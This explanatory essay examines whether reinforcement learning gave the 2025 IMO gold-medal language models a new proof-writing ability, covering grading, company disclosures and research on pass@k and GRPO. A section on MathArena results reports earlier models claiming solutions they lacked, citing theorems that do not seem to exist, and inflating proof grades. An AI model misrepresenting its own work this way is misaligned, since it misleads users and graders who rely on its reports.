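# The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad gold-medal results as evidence about reinforcement learning

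## What the two companies reported in July 2025, and the terms needed to read it

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition in which school students from more than a hundred countries write proofs for six hard problems. In July 2025 the AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a general language model had written proofs worth 35 of the 42 points on that year's paper, the minimum for a human contestant to win gold. Both companies credited new methods of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and the attempts that score well become more likely.

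The results bear on a dispute about what reinforcement learning does to a language model. Some researchers hold that it can build abilities the model did not have after learning from text. Others hold that it mostly makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Much of the earlier reinforcement learning on mathematics used problems with short answers that a program can check, whereas Olympiad problems require proofs, so the two gold scores seemed to offer new evidence. That evidence is hard to interpret because neither company published enough about its training to show what the training contributed, and both systems also used a lot of computation while working on the problems.

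### The competition and its marking

The first Olympiad took place in Romania in 1959. Each country sends up to six students, who sit one paper on each of two days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. A complete proof earns seven points, and partial progress earns fewer.

Students sat the 2025 papers on 15 and 16 July on the Sunshine Coast in Australia. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists the British marks and the medal boundaries, which were 35 for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze. The IMO's official *Results* table shows 630 contestants from 110 countries and 72 gold medals, though The Express Tribune put the number of gold-medal scores at 67. The gold boundary was high compared with those from 2006 to 2024, which ranged from 24 to 34. Five perfect solutions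 and nothing on the sixth problem earn exactly 35 points, so a contestant who scored nothing on the sixth and lost one point elsewhere received silver. Three of the six British students scored 7-7-7-7-7-0, as did both AI systems.

The people who mark the scripts are called coordinators. Evan Chen, who coordinated in 2024 and 2025 and writes online as vEnhance (2025), explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the organisers settle a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, including how many marks to give for typical kinds of partial progress. Coordinators then agree each student's marks with the leader of that student's team. Long or unusual proofs take more work to mark than short ones along expected lines, because coordinators have to check whether each step holds and decide how many marks to deduct for any gap.

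The first problem of the 2025 Olympiad shows what the marks are for. Call a line sunny if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For a given n of at least 3, take all the points (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b ≤ n + 1. For which k can n distinct lines cover all these points, with exactly k of the lines sunny? The answer is 0, 1 and 3. A student might guess this in a few minutes by trying small cases, but the guess alone earns very little. Most of the marks are for proving that these three values work for every n and that no other value, including k = 2, does.

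### How a language model comes to write proofs

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces the **base model**. The text includes textbooks, lecture notes and forums where people post solutions to competition problems, so a base model given an Olympiad problem can produce text that resembles a solution and may occasionally be correct. **Post-training** covers all the changes developers make to the weights after that, chiefly by two methods.

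In **supervised fine-tuning**, developers train a model to imitate example solutions written by people or other models, much as it imitated text in pretraining. If a stronger model wrote the examples, the method is called **distillation**, and the weaker model's resulting abilities may come more from the stronger model than from anything it worked out in training.

**Reinforcement learning** trains a model using scores of its own attempts, so it needs no example solutions. Suppose the model writes 16 attempts at one problem, and a scoring procedure gives three of them a reward of 1 and the other thirteen a reward of 0. The training step then adjusts the weights so that text like the three successful attempts becomes more probable and text like the failures less so. The developers repeat this over thousands of problems. Because the scores are the only feedback, the model learns nothing from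 a problem in a given round if all 16 attempts fail. Much of the doubt about whether reinforcement learning can create a new ability comes from this limitation, since the method appears to need some success before it has anything to strengthen.

Reinforcement learning can score a model's final answer or its whole argument, and this choice matters as much as the training procedure. With an **answer reward**, a program compares the model's final answer with a known one. Training on such automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It suits contests like the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On the sunny-lines problem, an answer reward would give full marks to "0, 1 and 3" even if the reasoning before it was nonsense. A **proof reward** scores the whole written argument, which must be read by a person or a **verifier**,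 a model that judges whether a proof is correct. Proof rewards are slower to compute and easier to get wrong.

**Test-time compute** is the computation a trained model uses to answer a new problem. It does not change the model's weights. The model can use it to reason at greater length, or to make many attempts in parallel, check them, and revise the best. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares one such procedure, "best-of-n", to several students who work separately, then meet to pick the best solution and submit only that one. An Olympiad score therefore reflects both the model and its answering procedure. Together, the two are a **gold-level system** if their score reaches the gold threshold.

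To separate what a model can do at all from what it does reliably, researchers use **pass@k**, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a base model solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.02. Its chance of solving the problem at least once is 1 − 0.98^32, or about 0.48, in 32 attempts and about 0.87 in 100. Suppose reinforcement learning raises pass@1 to 0.5. This is a large practical gain, because one attempt is now enough half the time, but 100 samples from the base model would usually have included a correct solution too. This is an example of **sharpening**, in which training makes solutions more likely that the base model could already produce. In **expansion**, the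 trained model solves a problem that the base model fails to solve within a stated number of attempts.

The definition has to state a number of attempts because no experiment can show that p is exactly zero. If p = 0.0001, a hundred attempts will all fail about 99 times in 100, and the problem will look the same as an impossible one. The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt among the k. This is trivial when the answer is an integer, but it is a good part of the difficulty when the answer is a proof. Olympiad graders see only one proof per problem, however many drafts a system has discarded.

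### The two announcements

OpenAI published first, on Saturday 19 July, when its researcher Alexander Wei posted the result on X. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces his thread. Wei described an unnamed, unreleased experimental reasoning model that worked under the contestants' rules: two sessions of four and a half hours, the official problem statements, no tools, no internet, and proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. It solved problems 1 to 5. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and settled each score only once they all agreed, for a total of 35 points.

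Google DeepMind followed on the Monday with *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), which reported the same total for the same five problems. The system was a version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Google's Gemini model follows several lines of reasoning at once. It too worked in natural language from the official statements and within the time limit. In 2024, by contrast, the company's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems for 28 points, a silver-medal score. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and the computing then took two to three days.

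Neither system solved Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025-by-2025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that only 6 of the 630 students got full marks on it and 55 others got partial marks. OpenAI's model returned "no answer" instead of a false proof.

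The main difference between the two reports was in the grading. Google DeepMind had entered officially, and IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they used for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score of 35 in a statement that Luong and Lockhart printed. OpenAI had not entered, as Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and hired its own graders. Noam Brown, a member of the OpenAI team, said that about two months earlier the IMO had invited the company to a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and according to Brown nobody offered it a natural-language option. The minimum score for gold was 35, so the graders' strictness could have decided the medal. Luong said in an interview for *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math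 Olympiad* that a team outside the official process might have lost one point and ended up with silver.

The official process was also partly informal. One coordinator, in a comment that readers discussed under the title *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, described company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. Normal marking, by contrast, uses a confidential scheme and lets coordinators consult colleagues. The coordinator named no company and said that no formal agreement governed AI participation.

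None of this gives much reason to doubt the two scores, because both companies published their proofs and anyone competent can check them. A participant in the same discussion read the answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected each to get the full seven marks, but complained that OpenAI's proof for problem 4 was roundabout. The research group Epoch AI also examined the proofs. Its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) is skeptical about how much the medals prove about progress, but it credits both systems with five solutions free of logical gaps, on a single submission each. OpenAI's proofs are oddly terse and read more like working notes than finished text. The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite them for readability but decided to post the originals.

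### What each company disclosed

Anyone can read the proofs, but outsiders cannot inspect the systems that produced them. The table shows what the two companies disclosed on the points that would help explain the scores.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | An "advanced version" of Gemini Deep Think; no details of the base model | An unnamed experimental reasoning model; no details of the base model |
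| Training data | Multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data; no amounts or origins | No information |
| Reward | "Novel" reinforcement learning; no account of how attempts earned their scores | General-purpose reinforcement learning for "hard-to-verify tasks"; no account of how attempts earned their scores |
| Hints and model solutions | A curated corpus of high-quality solutions, and general hints on IMO problems in the instructions; text of both unpublished | No mention of either; prompts unpublished |
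| Parallel attempts | Yes ("parallel thinking"); number unknown | Yes, with a multi-agent component; number unknown |
| Choice of the submitted proof | The model explores and combines several solutions before its final answer; no further detail | No information |
| Compute | Within the 4.5-hour sessions; hardware and quantity unknown | Hours of reasoning within the 4.5-hour sessions; hardware and quantity unknown |

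Google DeepMind's list is longer, and one item on it is ambiguous. Luong and Lockhart write that they "provided Gemini with access to" the corpus of solutions, which could mean either that the model trained on the corpus or that it could consult it during the contest. If the model trained on the solutions, they are a form of supervised data, and some of its proof-writing skill may come from imitating them. If it could consult them during the contest, it had a kind of reference book that no student had. The hints matter less, because students also get general advice on Olympiad problems from their coaches, but nobody can tell how general the hints were without seeing the text.

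OpenAI emphasized generality more. In the thread that Willison reproduced, Brown wrote that the model was not IMO-specific and that its new techniques made language models much better at tasks whose results are hard to verify. As an example, Brown contrasted an AIME answer, which is one integer, with an Olympiad proof, which runs to pages and takes experts hours to grade. Wei credited both general-purpose reinforcement learning and the scaling of test-time compute.

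The fullest account of OpenAI's work is *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast interview with Wei, Brown and their colleague Sheryl Hsu by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Wei says in it that the ideas began to come together about six months earlier, and that the push for the Olympiad lasted a couple of months, with a core team of three who relied on the company's wider work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. The technique was mostly Wei's. Colleagues were sceptical of it, but progress on hard-to-verify tasks won some of them over, at a time when much reinforcement learning still relied on verifiable rewards. About two months before the contest, one OpenAI researcher told Brown that two-to-one odds against a gold medal would be a good bet. So the result surprised people who knew the company's earlier models well. Their surprise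 has some value as evidence, but it doesn't show whether the unexpected gain came from the training, the extra computation, or the two combined.

The team said it had increased test-time compute but gave no figures. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, said reasoning time had grown from roughly a tenth of a minute a year earlier to a hundred minutes. Brown confirmed that the team had also scaled up parallel compute and that this had "a multi-agent component", but said they would probably not go into the exact techniques. Hsu said they had used a lot of compute on problem 6. Wei followed the model's partial progress during the night and checked the proofs by hand before the hired graders received them, out of curiosity by Wei's own account. Nobody in the interview describes a person choosing between candidate proofs or explains how the choice was made.

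To measure how much reinforcement learning contributed, one would want the same system's score without the new training, or the newly trained model's score when it writes a single proof with no parallel attempts. The announcements give neither score. Outsiders could not measure them, because OpenAI did not plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, and the version of Deep Think released to the public in August 2025 was, as Epoch AI pointed out, different from the gold-medal system. Outsiders also had no access to the base models, so they could not draw a few hundred samples from either one to check whether correct proofs were already among them.

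Official grading did not fill this gap. According to a note at the end of Google DeepMind's announcement, the IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but its review did not extend to "validating our system, processes, or underlying model". In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Dolinar said the IMO cannot validate the methods, including the amount of compute, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. The mathematician Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal as a student, said that as long as the competing teams choose their own test conditions, people should be careful about using such scores to compare AI systems with one another or with the human contestants, The Sizzle reported.

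Later publications have added little about the July 2025 systems. In February 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published results for newer versions of Deep Think, which scored up to 90 percent on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of Olympiad-style proof problems, as the company increased the computation per problem. The same post introduced Aletheia, a mathematics research agent that reached higher quality with less computation. These results show that scores depend strongly on test-time compute, at least for the models of early 2026. They do not cover training, including what reward was used to train the gold-medal model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a fuller technical description of its system, and the Sequoia interview remains the main source. Nvidia's official 2026 entry is an example of complete disclosure. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues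 (2026) released the trained models, the training data, the code, the number of attempts at each problem and the computing time.

### The Olympiad of 2026

The AI record of 35 points lasted a year. AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social-media company Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), each scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 Olympiad, held in Shanghai in July. According to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the first to do so. Huawei announced the same score for its system Celia on 22 July. Seven of the 666 human contestants had full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

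The conditions were clearer than in 2025. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit within a set time, and the IMO's organisers graded the submissions. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited all human intervention during the test. *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), a report in the Arabic-language daily Asharq Al-Awsat, says this ruled out hints, edits to the answers, and a person choosing among several solutions that the system had produced. This evaluation was separate from the students' competition, so the systems won no medals. The students' gold line that year was 29, which the 2025 score of 35 would have exceeded by six points.

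Publicly known models had caught up too. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the six problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported 42 points for all four. Those runs were unofficial, and The Straits Times does not describe how Das graded them, so they are weaker evidence than the two official scores.

Even the official scores measure whole systems, not models alone. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu's perfect score of 42 points came from a separate branch of its dots3-note Preview model. Some coverage wrongly credited the version released in August. The branch ran inside a purpose-built harness, a program that had it generate proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both ruled out tools in 2025, so the two years' scores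 are not strictly comparable. Asharq Al-Awsat noted in July that Huawei and Xiaohongshu had not published enough to compare the size of their models, their computing resources or the number of attempts. Xiaohongshu promised to publish a full technical report on architecture, training and evaluation within a week of the August release, but van Weelie found that it had not appeared by 17 August.

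## The case that reinforcement learning produced a new ability

The argument that reinforcement learning gave the gold-medal models something new rests on a comparison between the models of spring 2025 and those of July. At its strongest it runs like this:

1. In spring 2025 the best available language models were already excellent at problems with short answers, but they could not write sound proofs for fresh Olympiad problems.
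2. In July 2025 two models wrote complete and rigorous proofs for five such problems.
3. By the developers' own account, the main change in between was the reinforcement learning.
4. So the new training supplied an ability that was missing before.

The conclusion follows only if reinforcement learning can add new abilities, which is disputed. Its supporters therefore also rely on experiments with smaller models, where researchers can compare a model's performance on the same problems before and after training.

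### Proofs by the models of spring 2025

The best evidence on the earlier models comes from MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT that tests models on competitions as soon as the problems come out, before they can enter anyone's training data. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest with the same format as the IMO. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each model tried each problem four times. Four graders, all of whom had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one, wrote a marking scheme for every problem, and two of them marked each proof out of seven.

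Seven of the 11 models averaged two points or fewer out of 42, and one of their 168 proofs got full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10.3 points, was the only model released before the contest that did noticeably better. The top score of 12.6 went to a version of DeepSeek-R1 that came out two months later.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. They noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general, or called a crucial step trivial. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that do not seem to exist. On one problem, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the condition, then put only the number 2 in a box as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxing to training with answer rewards, which need a clearly marked final answer. When grading proofs, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 inflated scores by a factor of up to 22, even though they were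 given the marking scheme and a correct solution. o4-mini came much closer to the human marks.

In July the MathArena team repeated the exercise on the IMO, giving the models much more help (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *MathArena*). Each of six models wrote 32 proofs per problem and then judged its own proofs in a knockout tournament, so that human graders saw only the winner. The team ran the whole procedure four times. The table gives the average marks beside those of the two gold-medal systems.

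| Problem | Google DeepMind and OpenAI (each) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 7 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
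| Total | 35 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

None of the six models reached the bronze cutoff of 19 points, not even GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the contest. But GPT-5 averaged 91 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80 percent on four competitions that require only short answers. Both beat the top 1 percent of human entrants in the two contests for which Balunovic and colleagues had human figures. The gap between the models' scores on short answers and on proofs is the main reason to think that the earlier models lacked a distinct ability, since a general weakness at mathematics would have lowered both scores.

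Six problems are a small sample. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by MathArena's team, says that proof contests of this size can track the field's progress but cannot reliably rank models. The 19-point difference between GPT-5 and the gold-medal systems is probably too large for the small sample to matter. The most striking result is on Problem 2, a geometry problem on which the six models scored almost nothing and both gold-medal systems scored seven points. Even that may not show a new skill. On the USAMO's geometry problem, 9 of 44 attempts were correct, all by long algebraic computation, and Epoch AI describes the gold-medal solutions to Problem 2 as a similar grind.

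### What changed in July

The claim that the July proofs were rigorous is hard to dispute. Luong and Lockhart quote Dolinar's statement that the graders found Google DeepMind's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI's model also differed from earlier ones in when it claimed success. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a commentary, reproduces a post in which Wei says the model "knew" it had no correct solution to Problem 6. Wei says this ability was among the early signs that excited the team about the research. By contrast, Petrov and colleagues noted only two of the USAMO attempts, both by o3, in which a model conceded that it could not produce a rigorous solution.

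The strange style of OpenAI's proofs may also be a clue. Ernest Davis, quoted in the same commentary, observed that every earlier language model wrote proofs in smooth textbook prose whether they were right or wrong, while OpenAI's proofs read like an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. Miles Brundage took this as a sign of very heavy reinforcement learning. That seems plausible, because a model that had only imitated published proofs would presumably write like them. The style is weaker evidence about where the mathematics came from.

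The claim that reinforcement learning was the main change is harder to defend. Wei did write that progress on proofs required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards", and Google DeepMind also credited new reinforcement learning. But both companies also changed how much their systems computed during the contest, and Google DeepMind added the corpus of solutions and the hints. In a reply reproduced in the same commentary, Brown wrote that OpenAI's progress over the preceding months had also involved "collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data". He did not say what the data were or how the model trained on them. If they included written proofs for the model to imitate, supervised fine-tuning may have produced some of the improvement credited to reinforcement learning.

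Two versions of Google's Deep Think from the same summer allow a closer comparison. One achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 IMO. Epoch AI tested the other in an evaluation that Google commissioned, and *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* gives it a score equivalent to bronze. Epoch AI did not see it solve IMO problems that needed more creativity or more intricate proofs. The gold-medal version may have had better training, or it may simply have run for longer.

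### Experiments in which training expands what a model can solve

With a small model, researchers can sample hundreds of attempts before and after training and count the problems that become solvable. Most of the experiments use, or compare themselves with, an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It has the model write a group of attempts at one problem and gives each attempt an "advantage", which sets how strongly the update pushes its probability up or down:

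advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 3 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean reward is about 0.19 and the standard deviation about 0.39, so each success gets an advantage of about +2.1 and each failure about −0.5. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

The cleanest experiment is in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025). Outsiders don't know what text a commercial model was pretrained on, so the researchers pretrained their own model on synthetic arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. The model had 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They then applied GRPO with problems of different lengths and measured pass@128, counting an attempt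 as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

Zhang and colleagues found that on problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, so it only sharpened abilities the model already had. When they trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which were slightly longer than those the model had seen and which it could still occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and also on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain they report is 42 percent. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard. They think this explains the conflicting results in the literature. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with their trained successors on pass@k when k is large, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to testing on standard mathematics and coding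 problems that pretraining already covered well.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could carry the same arithmetic over to a new kind of story, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. It failed when the new setting made up none of the pretraining text, or only 0.1 percent. When the setting made up 1 percent, even in the form of the simplest two-operation problems, the trained model could solve problems of up to 20 operations in that setting. So reinforcement learning in this experiment combined pieces the base model already had into new solutions. This is encouraging for the view that reinforcement learning produced a new ability to write Olympiad proofs, since ordinary pretraining text surely contains the pieces of such proofs.

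They also tried mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model keeps learning to predict text, but from narrower and more relevant data. With total computation held fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems. So a gain attributed to reinforcement learning can depend a good deal on the stage before it, and neither company has described that stage for its gold-medal model.

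The other experiments use real language models, which are closer to Gemini than a 100-million-parameter model that does arithmetic. An early and much-cited one is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025). They proposed that earlier studies had found no expansion of the model's abilities because those studies trained on a single domain, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had explored much. According to Zhang and colleagues, ProRL improved performance on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models do badly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mingjie Liu's team saw new reasoning patterns emerge but also acknowledged a loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. ProRL therefore gives mixed support to the view that reinforcement learning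 produces new abilities.

Wen and colleagues criticize the usual pass@k measure on mathematics problems because it counts an attempt as a success if the final answer is right, and a base model with hundreds of tries can reach the right integer through bad reasoning. They counted an attempt only if a judge also found the reasoning accurate and complete. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on answers. Under the usual measure, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it as the number of attempts, k, grew. Under the stricter measure, it stayed behind on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The difference was small on two easier test sets, and the trained model did no better on one that contains many physics problems.

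The weak point here is the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues ran several times on each solution and checked by hand on some of the hardest problems. If it wrongly accepted even one of the base model's thousand attempts at a problem, the base model would get credit for solving it, and such errors would hide abilities that reinforcement learning had added. But the judge also had to reject incomplete reasoning, which may understate the base model's ability, since a model not trained to spell out its steps may omit some it could have supplied. Each AIME also has only 30 problems, so a visible gap may reflect only a few of them.

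Their paper also explains how an answer reward can improve reasoning that it never inspects. Let p be the probability that an attempt's reasoning is sound. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. For a large group of attempts whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

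unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ.

Sound reasoning gains probability whenever α is larger than β. With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, for example, sound attempts average about +1.4 and unsound ones about −0.16. The theorem assumes that some attempts in the group succeed, and if p is zero there is no sound attempt to reward, so it does not show that training creates sound reasoning from nothing. Training also does not select very precisely for sound reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, nearly all of the model's answers to the easier training questions were correct after 180 steps, but a substantial share of the solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

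In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) targeted problems on which a model fails every attempt. They drew 256 attempts per problem from the model and sorted the problems by how soon a correct answer appeared. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just past the limit of what it could solve, then ran ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They did this three times with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable.

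This is good evidence that a training procedure built around reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can do so alone, because the teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation. Several of the five starting models had also already been through post-training, but Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, and its pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7 to 45.6 percent. Some of the other starting scores look suspiciously low. One model, which Wen and colleagues relied on as their judge, solved only 16.7 percent of AIME 2024 with 256 attempts at each problem. If the test cut off long answers, part of the measured gain may come from models learning to finish within the length limit.

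Another method never rewards success at all. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, start from the fact that many checks can prove an attempt wrong but cannot prove it right. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes every available test may have bugs too. So they only made failed attempts less likely, and did so more strongly when a larger share of the group had passed. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on programming problems and got these results on the test set CodeContests:

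| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Negative-only training | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO greatly improved the model's success rate on the first attempt but slightly lowered its chance of solving a problem within 512 attempts. Negative-only training had nearly the opposite effect, and the model then solved many problems that it had failed in all 512 earlier attempts. This is probably because making common failures less likely leaves more probability for rare approaches. These results do not establish whether those approaches were absent before training or only rarer than 1 in 512. On mathematics, where the model had to look for errors in its own solutions, pass@16 rose by only one or two points. The model was nearly always right when it rejected a solution, but it caught only about an eighth of its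 wrong ones.

Except in Wen and colleagues' case, the expansion came from changing the ordinary recipe through longer training, better-chosen problems, a few solutions from a teacher, or a different use of failures. That fits the view fairly well, since both companies described their methods as new. But the experiments used numerical answers or computer programs, and none trained a model to write Olympiad proofs. They make it plausible that reinforcement learning could have supplied the missing ability in 2025, but they don't show that it did.

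### The earlier models had reinforcement learning too

The main objection to the before-and-after argument is that it compares two models trained with reinforcement learning, so it does not directly show what either company's base model could do. The models that did so badly on the USAMO were reasoning models, which developers build by applying reinforcement learning to a base model. MathArena does not provide the missing base-model results, because Balunovic and colleagues left out non-reasoning models, saying that they consistently do worse. Even those would mostly have been chat models with some post-training.

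Defenders of the view can reply that this makes the comparison stronger evidence. The earlier models had strong pretraining and plenty of reinforcement learning on answers, but they still could not write proofs because they had not been rewarded for rigour. Answer rewards give full marks to a lucky guess from small cases, so they do not discourage the habit that ruined so many of the USAMO proofs. The flawed reasoning that Wen and colleagues found behind correct answers fits this account. OpenAI then went beyond verifiable rewards, and its model produced sound proofs. On this argument, a base model with pretraining alone must have been even further from writing such proofs, since pretraining and answer rewards together had not been enough.

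The last step of this reply is doubtful because it assumes that a trained model can do whatever its base model could. The experiments above contain counterexamples. GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@512, and in the curriculum study, plain GRPO cut a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6 to 55.4 percent. Training on answers can evidently lose solutions that the earlier model would have found in enough attempts. The boxed answers and skipped steps may also be bad habits that answer rewards taught the models. If so, part of the improvement in July may have come from removing those habits, with no new ability involved.

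Outsiders cannot sample the base models, so the closest evidence comes from one of MathArena's judges, who looked through some of the 32 drafts behind each submitted IMO proof. A tournament chose the submitted proof from these finished drafts. The judge found most of the drafts very weak and guessed that the models would have scored below 10 percent without the tournament. GPT-5 scored 38 percent with it. If the guess is roughly right, the models had already written some proofs that were much better than their typical draft.

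## The case that reinforcement learning made an existing ability reliable

If the MathArena judge was right that a few good proofs lay among many weak drafts, the models of spring 2025 may already have been able to write Olympiad proofs, but did so too rarely to score well. On the sharpening view, pretraining on textbooks and forum solutions had supplied the ideas, and reinforcement learning made the models use them reliably. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) states the general position that reinforcement learning concentrates a base model's output on lines of reasoning that already had a high probability, rather than teaching it fundamentally new reasoning.

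AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used reinforcement learning to surpass every human at Go. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning works differently for language models because they have far more possible moves. A model that started from random output would almost never produce a text that earned a reward, so training has to start from a pretrained model. That model's attempts then stay close to what it learned from text. Training discourages attempts that stray far from it, since most are nonsense and earn no reward.

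### Why training needs a first success

GRPO trains a model only on its own attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts would contain a success only 1.6 percent of the time, so training would need about 60 groups, on average, to produce a success to reinforce. If the model succeeded once in a million attempts, training would need more than 60,000 groups.

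Before training, developers often discard problems that the model never solves. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trained a small model to write proofs, removed every problem on which no attempt succeeded, as well as those the starting model solved at least 70 percent of the time. This saves computation, but it also means the model never trains on problems wholly out of its reach.

There are two ways around the limit. A reward that gives partial credit can score a poor attempt above a hopeless one, even when neither is a solution. Practice on easier problems also changes the weights that the model uses on harder ones, so a first success on a harder problem may appear later in training. The arithmetic experiments of Zhang, Neubig and Yue worked in this second way.

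### The support argument

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, turned the need for a first success into a theorem. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the base model answers problem x with the text y, and let π(y | x) be the same probability after training. The "support" of each model is the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero. The theorem states that

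support of π ⊆ support of q.

If the base model gives a correct answer zero probability, that answer is never sampled or rewarded, so no update can raise its probability. Therefore, as the number of attempts grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's.

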